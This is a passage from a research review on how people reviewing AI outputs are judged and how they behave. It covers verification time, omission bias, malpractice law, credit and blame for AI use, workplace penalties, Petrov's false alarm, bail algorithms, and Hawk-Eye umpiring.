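Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, last revised November 2025), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how AI predictions affect radiologists' speed and accuracy. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was, or both. They spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. The AI predictions slowed them by about 4%, or seven seconds, and didn't make them more accurate on average.

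This is surprising, because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both were looking at the same X-ray. If a radiologist is suspicious of a faint shadow and the AI flags it too, their agreement is weaker confirmation than a separate test would be.

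The clinical history did reduce the radiologists' average error by 4%. A reviewer who delays an output may therefore gain less from looking at the same image again than from reading the patient's notes. But nobody in this experiment was delaying an output, and the patients' real treatment was already over, so the experiment can't show what harm a delay would have done them.

In other studies, AI made reviewers faster. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors looking for bulging arteries in brain scans took 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without, and they found 97% of the bulges with AI and 88% without. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check whether a debt-collection claim meets the requirements for a ruling when the defendant hasn't responded. They were 26% faster and 5.3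 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant that cited its evidence, possibly because the citations saved them from searching the file. But *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* pooled four studies of CT scans and found no clear difference between reading times with and without AI, though the individual results varied widely.

All these figures are for whole cases, so none isolates the extra time a reviewer spends because they doubt an output. The closest is still the extra minute that radiologists spent on safety-net examinations in the study by Eisemann and colleagues.

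A deployer can't set a sensible time limit for verification based on the length of the output. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about AI in scientific research, points out that a brief answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. Verification also takes time when the output proves to be sound, and the reviewer then has no correction to show for it.

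### Whether people forgive harm from waiting

People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* pooled 21 samples and found a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The true figure could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished.

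Omission bias can also affect the decision-maker. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a physician who is unsure whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to a stroke patient with mild symptoms. The physician may worry more about causing a bleed than about the damage from leaving the clot untreated. If the people judging a reviewer share this bias, they will be more lenient when a patient deteriorates while the reviewer is checking than when a drug the reviewer approved causes a bleed.

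A duty to act should make inaction harder to excuse, as when a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers. Participants judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, but the difference was smaller in roles with more responsibility.

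Responsibility for others may also make people more willing to act. Scientific American describes a study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu outbreak that carried a 10% risk of death and a vaccine that carried a 5% risk. Those playing a doctor, a parent or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding only for themselves.

These results don't show a full reversal, in which people would blame a doctor more for waiting than for causing the same harm by acting. The vaccine study also measured choices, not blame. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, found that some participants had the opposite bias, preferring harm from action to harm from inaction, but that doesn't show that a duty to act caused it.

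*A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Prentice and Koehler, 2003) found no omission bias in an experiment with 211 students acting as mock jurors. The students judged a malpractice case about a cancer patient who died after her doctor either switched her treatment or left it unchanged. The treatment she ended up on was either conventional or unconventional, and experts testified in every version that the other treatment would have saved her. The doctor was judged negligent by 58% of the students for switching and 56% for not switching, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Whether the treatment was conventional mattered more. When the doctor had switched, 68% of the students assigned blame if the new treatment was unconventional and 48% if it was conventional. When the students deliberated in small juries, 76% of the juries found against the doctor who chose the unconventional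 treatment and 50% against the one who chose the conventional treatment.

Baron and Ritov replied that omission bias remains when researchers use better methods, and that the preference for what is normal is too small to explain it. They think people mostly care whether someone caused the harm directly. That would favour a radiologist who waits, because the clot damages the brain, whereas a radiologist who approves t-PA causes the bleed more directly. If Prentice and Koehler are right, the hospital's usual practice matters more. Jurors would go easier on a fifteen-minute check if every radiologist there made one, and might be harsh on a radiologist who was the only one.

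Waiting sometimes requires the reviewer to act. Some systems carry out an output automatically unless the reviewer stops it within, say, a minute. The reviewer then approves the output by doing nothing, so any leniency towards inaction would benefit a reviewer who lets it through. The deployer's choice of default may therefore affect which mistake brings the reviewer more blame.

### Lawsuits over late diagnoses

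Courts often consider harm caused by waiting when patients sue over a delayed diagnosis. The patient has to prove that the doctor should have acted sooner and that acting sooner would have helped. The doctor is liable only for the harm the delay added, not for the illness itself.

Hand made a similar distinction in the barge case. An attendant on board couldn't have prevented the collision, so the owner could recover all the collision damage. But two tugs with pumps were close by, and an attendant would have noticed the leak and called them in time. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the two companies whose employees had let the barges drift bore the rest.

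When the patient is already ill, it is harder to tell how much harm the delay caused. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a British doctor told a man that a lump was harmless, and the resulting nine-month delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because he would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment. Washington State's Supreme Court let a claim go to a jury in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), where a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%.

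The first approach gives reviewers a good deal of protection for short delays. Suppose a reviewer's habit of double-checking cuts each patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 35%. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 more would fail to recover, yet none of them could prove that they would probably have recovered with faster treatment. If a court instead compensated each patient for the lost chance, each of the 650 who didn't recover might claim 5% of the full damages. (These figures are also invented.)

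The doctors in both cases failed to recognise the disease. They weren't delaying action to verify it. The same is true of the radiologist who missed the chest cancer in the mock suit Brown University describes. A reviewer who is checking an output has a better explanation for the lost time, but they also know the patient may need urgent treatment, so they have less excuse for taking too long.

### An experiment on delay

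No published experiment seems to have varied whether a reviewer waited to verify an AI output. *Don't blame me* (2026) measured how long people overseeing a system took to decide and how responsible they felt, but it varied the number of actions they could choose from. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan twice, but the harm in that case came from wrongly overriding the AI and missing a bleed, not from the extra time. The manual-mode experiments varied whether a person could take over.

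The t-PA story would suit an experiment on delay. The radiologist would either approve the AI's recommendation immediately or hold it for fifteen minutes to check. The AI would be right or wrong, and the patient would recover or be left disabled. Each of the eight resulting versions would go to a different group of participants. Two more versions would end before revealing whether the AI was right or how the patient did, to show how people judge the decision itself. In another version, the radiologist could spend the same fifteen minutes on other work, to test whether people give credit for the check or only object to the wait.

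Participants would decide whether the radiologist was negligent and rate how much the radiologist was to blame. They could also answer two questions from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*: whether the radiologist should have prevented the harm, and whether reasonable effort would have been enough to prevent it. The researchers would need about 400 people per version to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions.

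All participants would read how many errors a check catches and the average cost of the delay, using the figures from the worked example. Half would be told that 4% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and half that 2% are. If people judge by the cost-benefit test, they should blame the radiologist more for approving immediately at 4% and more for waiting at 2%, whatever happened to the patient. If they judge by the result, the error rate will make little difference, and they will blame the radiologist for waiting when the AI was right and for approving immediately when it was wrong.

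## Who gets the credit when the outcome is good?

Most outputs that a reviewer handles turn out fine, but nearly all the experiments described so far are about harm. The pharmacist whose check cut the risk of harm from 5% to 1% illustrates what they leave out. If she verifies 1,000 doses, 950 patients would have been fine without the check, she prevents harm to 40, and 10 are harmed despite the check.

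The 10 will produce complaints. The 950 correct approvals look the same as if she had pressed the button without reading. The hospital pays her to make the 40 corrections, but those patients go home well, and nobody sees the injuries she prevented. So even if people were equally ready to praise and to blame, she would hear mostly about the 10.

### Paying people who delegate

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) measured credit and blame in money. They had 149 people at a German university each solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For 76 people the agent was a fellow participant, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room. The researchers drew one of the ten puzzles at random and paid the bonus if the chosen answer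 to it was right.

The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. They named an amount for each possible choice and result before learning what had happened. The average amounts were:

| Agent on offer | Answer | Pay change for using own answers | Pay change for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Right | +20.28 | +20.94 |
| Human | Wrong | +7.29 | +8.26 |
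| Machine | Right | +23.78 | +27.00 |
| Machine | Wrong | +8.53 | +12.96 |

On average people paid a reward even after a failure, so "blame" here means a smaller reward.

Delegators lost no recognition for a success, whether they delegated to a person or a machine. After a failure, delegating to a person made no clear difference, but people who delegated to a machine earned 4.43 units (44 cents) more than those who relied on their own answers. That was the only statistically significant difference between delegating and not delegating. If delegation had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

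Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The evidence is thin. Delegating to the machine also earned 3.22 units more after a success, nearly as much as after a failure, so participants may simply have approved of using the machine. The paper also doesn't report a direct test of whether, after a failure, having delegated to a machine helped more than having delegated to a person.

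The result itself made a much bigger difference. A wrong answer cost decision-makers between 12.7 and 15.3 units, although luck partly determined which puzzle came up. Outcome bias would predict this effect, and this time real money was at stake.

Participants didn't seem to expect any leniency for using a machine. Although 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the human, the difference could be due to chance. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate to either.

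Delegators in this experiment never saw the agent's answer before it took effect. They were more like managers who decide to install an AI system, or reviewers who approve everything unread, than reviewers who check the output.

### How much credit goes to the machine

The participants in that experiment could reward only a person. When people can also credit the machine, the human may get less credit.

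Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car has right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Versions of the story differ in whether the assistant is on and whether the driver avoids a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed, from −100 to 100, that the driver and the AI were each responsible.

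| Effect of switching the AI on | Driver's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Crash happened | −28 | +47 |

When the AI was on, participants held it 86 points more responsible for a safe outcome than for a crash, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. After a crash, participants rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI, but when the driver avoided the crash, they rated the driver and the AI about equally. Ratings of praise and blame followed the same pattern.

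A driver who heeds a correct warning is in much the same position as a radiologist who accepts a correct alert. In this story, the AI's help reduced the driver's responsibility for the good outcome more than for the bad one.

Participants may have rated the AI well because they thought it did its job by warning the driver, whether or not the warning prevented the crash. When there was a crash, they may have thought the driver failed to react in time. They might have blamed the AI much more if it had stayed silent. Longin and colleagues also recruited the people who read about a crash separately from those who read about a safe outcome, so the two groups may have differed.

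They point out that human advisers also get more credit for good results than blame for bad ones, which would mean the pattern isn't specific to AI. Their follow-up with a non-AI warning system could have helped settle this, but it included only the crash, with no good outcome to compare.

People were less generous to machines in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), an earlier study by the team behind the job-applicant and emergency-patient experiments. It included two experiments with about 200 people each, using the records of real defendants in Florida. In one, an AI program or a second judge advised a judge on whether to grant bail. In the other, an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements such as that the judge or program should be praised for protecting the defendant's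 rights.

Participants blamed AI decision-makers about as much as human ones, but praised the AI 0.46 points less. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame a machine out of a general urge to condemn harm, while praise is partly meant to encourage someone, which makes little sense for software. There was no clear difference in praise or blame between human and AI advisers.

In the advice experiment, the judge always followed the advice, and participants rated only the adviser. The experiment therefore can't show how much praise a judge gets for approving good advice or for overriding bad advice.

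The two studies' findings about machines can both be true, because an AI system could get more credit than blame and still get less credit than a person. Longin and colleagues compared the credit an AI got with the blame it got, whereas Lima and colleagues compared the praise an AI got with the praise a human would get in the same job.

The results for humans are harder to reconcile, because delegators kept all their credit for a success while drivers lost much of theirs. The difference may come from how the researchers measured credit. Nobody can pay a machine, so people who won a bonus and wanted to reward someone could pay only the delegator. A question about responsibility prompts people to consider what each party contributed, and the warning clearly helped.

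Both studies found that humans get slightly less blame for bad outcomes when they use a machine. In the bank experiments, a human got a larger share of the responsibility when working with an AI system than with a human colleague, but those experiments didn't compare working with AI to working alone.

### A higher bar for credit

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) gives a philosophical reason to expect people who use AI to lose credit but keep the blame. People can deserve blame for a bad result just because they were careless, even if they did very little. To deserve credit for a good result, they have to put in effort, show some talent or give something up. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot has done none of these things, so they deserve little credit if the essay is good but are still at fault if it is full of invented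 facts.

As more jobs consist of supervising AI, a growing number of people who used to write reports or make recommendations are likely to oversee systems that produce them. Much of the work will probably be good, but the supervisors won't be able to claim it as their own achievement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this an "achievement gap". *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users of generative AI as "losing on both sides", since they take full responsibility for the result but share the credit with the system.

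Some of the same researchers tested the idea on 1,802 people in four countries. In Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues' *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), someone called Robin skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin either wrote the post by hand, generated it with a standard large language model such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a model personalised by further training on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

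The table gives the change in Robin's rating compared with writing the post by hand. (A programming error spoiled the handwritten version in Singapore.)

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| US | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

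Using the standard model significantly reduced credit in all three countries. Using AI did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, and it increased blame in the UK. These results support the argument well.

Robin lost much less credit with the personalised model, and none of those losses was statistically significant. People apparently took into account the effort Robin had put into the earlier writing. Reviewers can rarely point to similar effort, because they usually had no part in making the system.

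However, Robin is a careless reviewer who only skims the post. Porsdam Mann and colleagues' reasoning implies that a reviewer who spends an hour checking the facts deserves credit for that effort, even if the AI wrote every word. Earp and colleagues didn't include a case in which Robin checks the post carefully, so it isn't clear whether the public would agree.

Part of the asymmetry between blame and credit has nothing to do with AI. Robin got more blame for a harmful post than credit for a useful one even when writing by hand, although the researchers warn that the two ratings may not be comparable.

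### The social penalty for using AI at work

Later research examines how people judge colleagues who use AI, whether or not the work turns out well. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and people did judge AI users that way.

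In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a 2024 poster, people thought an employee who had used AI was lazier than one who had got help elsewhere or had worked alone. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

The penalty for using AI applies even when the work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. People are also less willing to help a colleague who works with AI, according to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026).

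The size of the penalty depends on the task. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people objected far less to using AI for code or schedules than for social tasks, where it suggested that the user didn't care. The penalty may also shrink over time. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that as AI becomes standard at work, colleagues infer less about someone from their use of it and respond more to the results.

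Most of these studies are about people who chose to use AI. A radiologist whose hospital installed an AI system didn't choose it in the same way, so colleagues might be more understanding.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) comes closer to a reviewer's situation. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and then decided whether to switch. An evaluator would help choose 30% of them for a second job at double pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their final accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

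Workers switched to the AI's advice in 26.2% of cases when they knew their switching was visible, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They had been told that the evaluator wanted the most accurate worker for the same task with the same AI, so following good advice should in principle have counted in their favour. Assuring them that the evaluator knew about their strong track record didn't help.

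The workers' fears were reasonable. Almog later had rehired workers evaluate each other, with pay that depended on how accurate their eventual partner would be. On average they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker could therefore lose more by accepting three correct recommendations than by making a mistake. (The evaluators weren't necessarily being irrational. If two workers have the same final score, the one who switched less often probably had more right answers to begin with, and an evaluator might expect that skill to matter next time.)

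In another part of the experiment, Almog let workers choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on the AI. They seem to have feared that agreeing with the AI, even correctly, would make them look as if they had no opinion of their own.

### Stanislav Petrov

None of these experiments measured the credit a reviewer gets for a correct override. The most famous real example involves Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer on 26 September 1983 at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Cold War tensions were high. Three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner.

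According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Oko's computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, and together the launches counted as an attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures didn't confirm any launch. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

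He later explained that a surprise attack had seemed unlikely even then, that a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, and that the system was new and false alarms were known to happen. An investigation found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

According to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Petrov's superior General Yury Votintsev at first praised him and promised him a reward. Petrov never got the reward, and he was reprimanded for not describing the incident in the war diary.

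Petrov said he went unrewarded because the false alarm had embarrassed his superiors and the influential scientists responsible for the system, and the army would have had to punish them if it had officially rewarded him. Other reviewers could face the same difficulty, because a correct override is also evidence that the system was wrong. An organisation can't celebrate the override without drawing attention to a mistake by whoever built or bought the system.

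Accounts differ in how harshly they say the army treated him:

- WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports Petrov's statement that the reprimand was for mistakes in his logbook. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* adds that he wasn't punished for the decision itself.
- A press article held by the National Security Archive cites a *Washington Post* account in which his superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly.
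- History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* attributes the lack of a reward to the state's unwillingness to admit that its system had failed.
- RallyPoint reports that the army moved him to a less sensitive post and that he retired early, though Petrov denied that anyone had forced him out. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, he left in 1984 to become a senior engineer at the institute that had created the warning system, which doesn't sound like disgrace.

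These versions are mostly compatible, but it remains uncertain whether the reprimand was an ordinary punishment for poor record-keeping or a pretext. Podvig notes that there are almost no documents about Soviet incidents of this kind, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Petrov received public credit only much later. According to popular accounts, the story emerged in 1998 through Votintsev's memoirs, although Podvig cites articles that Votintsev published in a military history journal in 1993. By the time Petrov received the Dresden peace prize in 2013, the press was calling him the man who saved the world.

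Podvig thinks that title exaggerates the danger. Petrov could contradict the alarm but not stop it, and it seems to have gone automatically up to the General Staff. Officers there would probably have recognised it as false without his report. If they hadn't, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

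If credit depends on how much someone changed the outcome, Petrov may deserve less than the legend gives him, because the officers above him might have dismissed the alarm without him. But he couldn't be sure what they would do with his report, and his reasons for distrusting the alarm were good either way.

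## How does the prospect of blame change what reviewers do?

Petrov had to report on the alarm before he knew how his superiors would react. Other reviewers also have to decide before they know the reaction, though most can guess how an employer, a court or the press would treat a mistake. If they expect less blame for a mistake made by following the AI, they have a reason to approve outputs they doubt.

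### The incentive to approve

Suppose an AI system recommends one dose and the pharmacist thinks a different one is right. One of the two is correct, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. If she approves the AI's dose and it is wrong, she can say she relied on the AI, so she faces 1 unit of blame. If she overrides it and she is wrong, she faces 2 units.

She thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong. Her expected penalty is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units for approving and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units for overriding. If she wants to minimize her penalty, she will approve, even though she thinks the other dose is more likely to be right. With these invented penalties, she would override only if she put the chance of an AI error above two-thirds. If she cared only about the patient, she would override whenever it was above one-half. Her approvals between those two points are defensive, because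 they protect her but make the patient more likely to get the wrong dose. If her employer were instead harsher on wrong approvals than on wrong overrides, she would override too often.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a general model. In their main example, a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. Let $p$ be the chance, in the judge's own opinion, that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released. A judge who faces no extra penalty for contradicting the algorithm releases the defendant if

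$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

Here $c_I$ is the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and $c_{II}$ is the cost of releasing someone who doesn't. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would suffer an extra cost $\Delta$ (delta) for releasing someone against that advice who then misbehaves. The judge releases the defendant only if

$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

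If $c_I$ is 1 and $c_{II}$ is 4, a judge with no extra penalty releases anyone with a risk of up to 20%. An extra penalty $\Delta$ of 5 lowers that limit to 10%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 15% therefore goes to jail, although the judge thinks release would be better. The 15% already includes anything the judge learned from the algorithm, so the penalty alone changes the decision. Jailing the defendant also wastes information that only the judge has, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

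McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that any extra weight a judge gives to mistakes made against a recommendation might come from blame, through audits or a public backlash, or from ordinary loss aversion. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a judge may treat the recommendation as the default and feel worse about a mistake that departs from it. The two causes would look the same in a record of decisions.

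Reviewers may also worry about how their reliance on the AI looks, which discourages them from accepting its output. The freelancers in Almog's experiment switched to the AI's answer less often when an evaluator could see them do it. They also spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the freelancers got no better at choosing when to switch. A radiologist who approves doubtful alerts to avoid a lawsuit could also reject sound ones for fear of looking dependent on the software.

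### Bail decisions in Kentucky

The best field evidence on the incentive to approve comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which covers about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

The officer also worked out a risk score from a checklist. For example, a defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 points for a history of drug or alcohol abuse (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the number of points.

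In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges require no money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and officers kept calculating the score the same way. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Most algorithms provide a prediction and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which of them changes people's decisions. In Kentucky, judges had access to predictions before a new law introduced recommendations. If recommendations only inform judges of a defendant's risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already learn the risk level. If recommendations also reduce the consequences judges face for mistakes, lenient bail should have become more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

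Albright expects the second result because the public sees a judge's mistakes only when the judge was too lenient. Nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved, so judges have a reason to be harsh. But once the law recommends leniency, a judge whose lenient decision goes wrong can say that they followed the recommendation.

Lenient bail did become more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Compared with the trend among high-risk defendants, it rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half.

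Albright then looked at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is hardly safer than one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. At that line, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher on the moderate side. Differences in labels and criminal records had already produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

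Hearing the risk level was optional for judges before the law and compulsory after it, so some of the increase might come from judges hearing risk levels for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used them, Albright compared decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, a rise of 30 to 40% in lenient decisions for marginal cases.

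Judges also became more lenient where the risk level could hardly have given them new information. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

This is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but weaker evidence that protection from blame was the reason. Albright didn't measure how much blame judges expected or received, and says only that the results are "consistent with" lower liability. Judges may have treated the law as an instruction, or as a sign of what the public wanted. Some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

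The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York judges, after a different reform, said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In vignette experiments by Ozer and colleagues, the public did not blame judges less for following an algorithm. Judges may still expect an algorithm to protect them from blame, however, and a law may be a better excuse than an algorithm.

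The recommendation was also far from irresistible. Judges still required money from about half of the defendants for whom the law advised against it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. (This is a different measure from Albright's, because a defendant who has to post money can still go free by paying.)

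More agreement with the algorithm may not make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge's private doubts contain useful information, so ignoring them does harm. But if most judges' doubts are no better than guesses, a judge who follows the algorithm to avoid blame may do better than one who acts on those doubts.

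### Judges facing re-election

If fear of blame affects decisions, judges should behave differently when they have more to fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests this using competitive elections, in which opponents can attack a judge for mistakes. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Angelova and colleagues report that judges normally released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

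Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Soon afterwards, they returned to their usual behavior. The number of defendants who committed crimes or missed court changed little, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

This study comes closer to testing the effect of blame than the Kentucky study does, because the judges' exposure to public criticism changed while the algorithm stayed the same. But a judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. Recommendations to release would give a clearer test, because judges who follow the algorithm to avoid blame should also follow those more often, while judges who want to look tough should follow them less.

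### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

The roles were reversed in professional tennis, where a person made the decision and a machine could overrule it. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when tournaments introduced reviews by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where a ball landed to within a few millimetres. From 2006, players could challenge an umpire's call, and a large screen then showed the whole stadium whether the umpire had been right.

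The researchers compared 109 matches without these reviews and 589 matches with them. Before reviews began, umpires got 13.9% of close calls (balls landing within 100 mm of the line) wrong. Afterwards, that error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%. The overall fall isn't statistically significant once the researchers allow for differences between points and between matches.

The change in the kind of mistake umpires made is clearer. The error rate rose by 34%, or 8.5 percentage points, for balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, and fell for balls that landed just inside the line. Umpires called 49% of the closest balls in, up from 42.8%. A tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to favor "in" calls.

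A wrong "out" call had become the more embarrassing mistake. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and a player challenges it, the player wins the point, which is the correct result. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and can't resume from the same position, so the umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replay the point or award it to the challenger. One of the players is often furious, in front of a crowd that has just seen the mistake on a screen.

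Almog and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a model in which the umpire chooses how closely to watch the ball and how sure to be before calling it out. Watching more closely takes effort but makes the umpire surer of where the ball landed. An umpire who fears mistakes in general will watch more closely. An umpire who particularly fears wrong "out" calls will also demand more certainty before making one, and so will mistakenly call more balls "in".

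The researchers used calls from before the reviews to estimate how much effort attention took, treating wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls as equally bad. They then assumed that the ball stayed as hard to see, and calculated how much worse each mistake must have become for umpires to explain the later calls. They estimated that umpires cared about as much as before about wrong "in" calls, but 37% more about wrong "out" calls.

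In the model, this extra weight applies only when a player challenges the call, and players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls. Averaged over all wrong "out" calls, the increase is closer to 17%. Both estimates of the increase depend on the model's assumptions, because the study did not ask umpires how they felt.

Umpires' fear for their careers probably wasn't the main cause, because the tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess them during this period. Television viewers could already see Hawk-Eye's verdicts before the reviews began, but the reviews meant that a verdict could also overturn an umpire's call during a match. However, only seven of the tournaments had no reviews, and nearly all of those came before the tournaments that did, so other changes over the same years could have contributed.

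Something similar may be happening in baseball. Fox News reports that umpires called fewer strikes in 2026, after the major leagues let players appeal calls to an automated system. But the leagues redefined the strike zone at the same time, which could explain the drop on its own.

Reviewers can face the same kind of imbalance as the umpires, although the umpires weren't reviewing an AI's output. If a hospital investigates every cancer its radiologists miss but no unnecessary recalls, they have a reason to accept doubtful alerts. They may also look at the scans more carefully, so the total number of mistakes could go up or down.

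### Feeling responsible for a crash

Reviewers may also blame themselves, and this could affect how carefully they work. *Don't blame me* tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI system narrows their choices. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Whenever the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

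A correct action was available in each of the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated their own responsibility from 1 to 7.

Participants with only one permitted action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. Those with two, four or six actions felt about equally responsible. Participants could always have rejected everything, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They don't seem to have seen approving or doing nothing as much of a choice.

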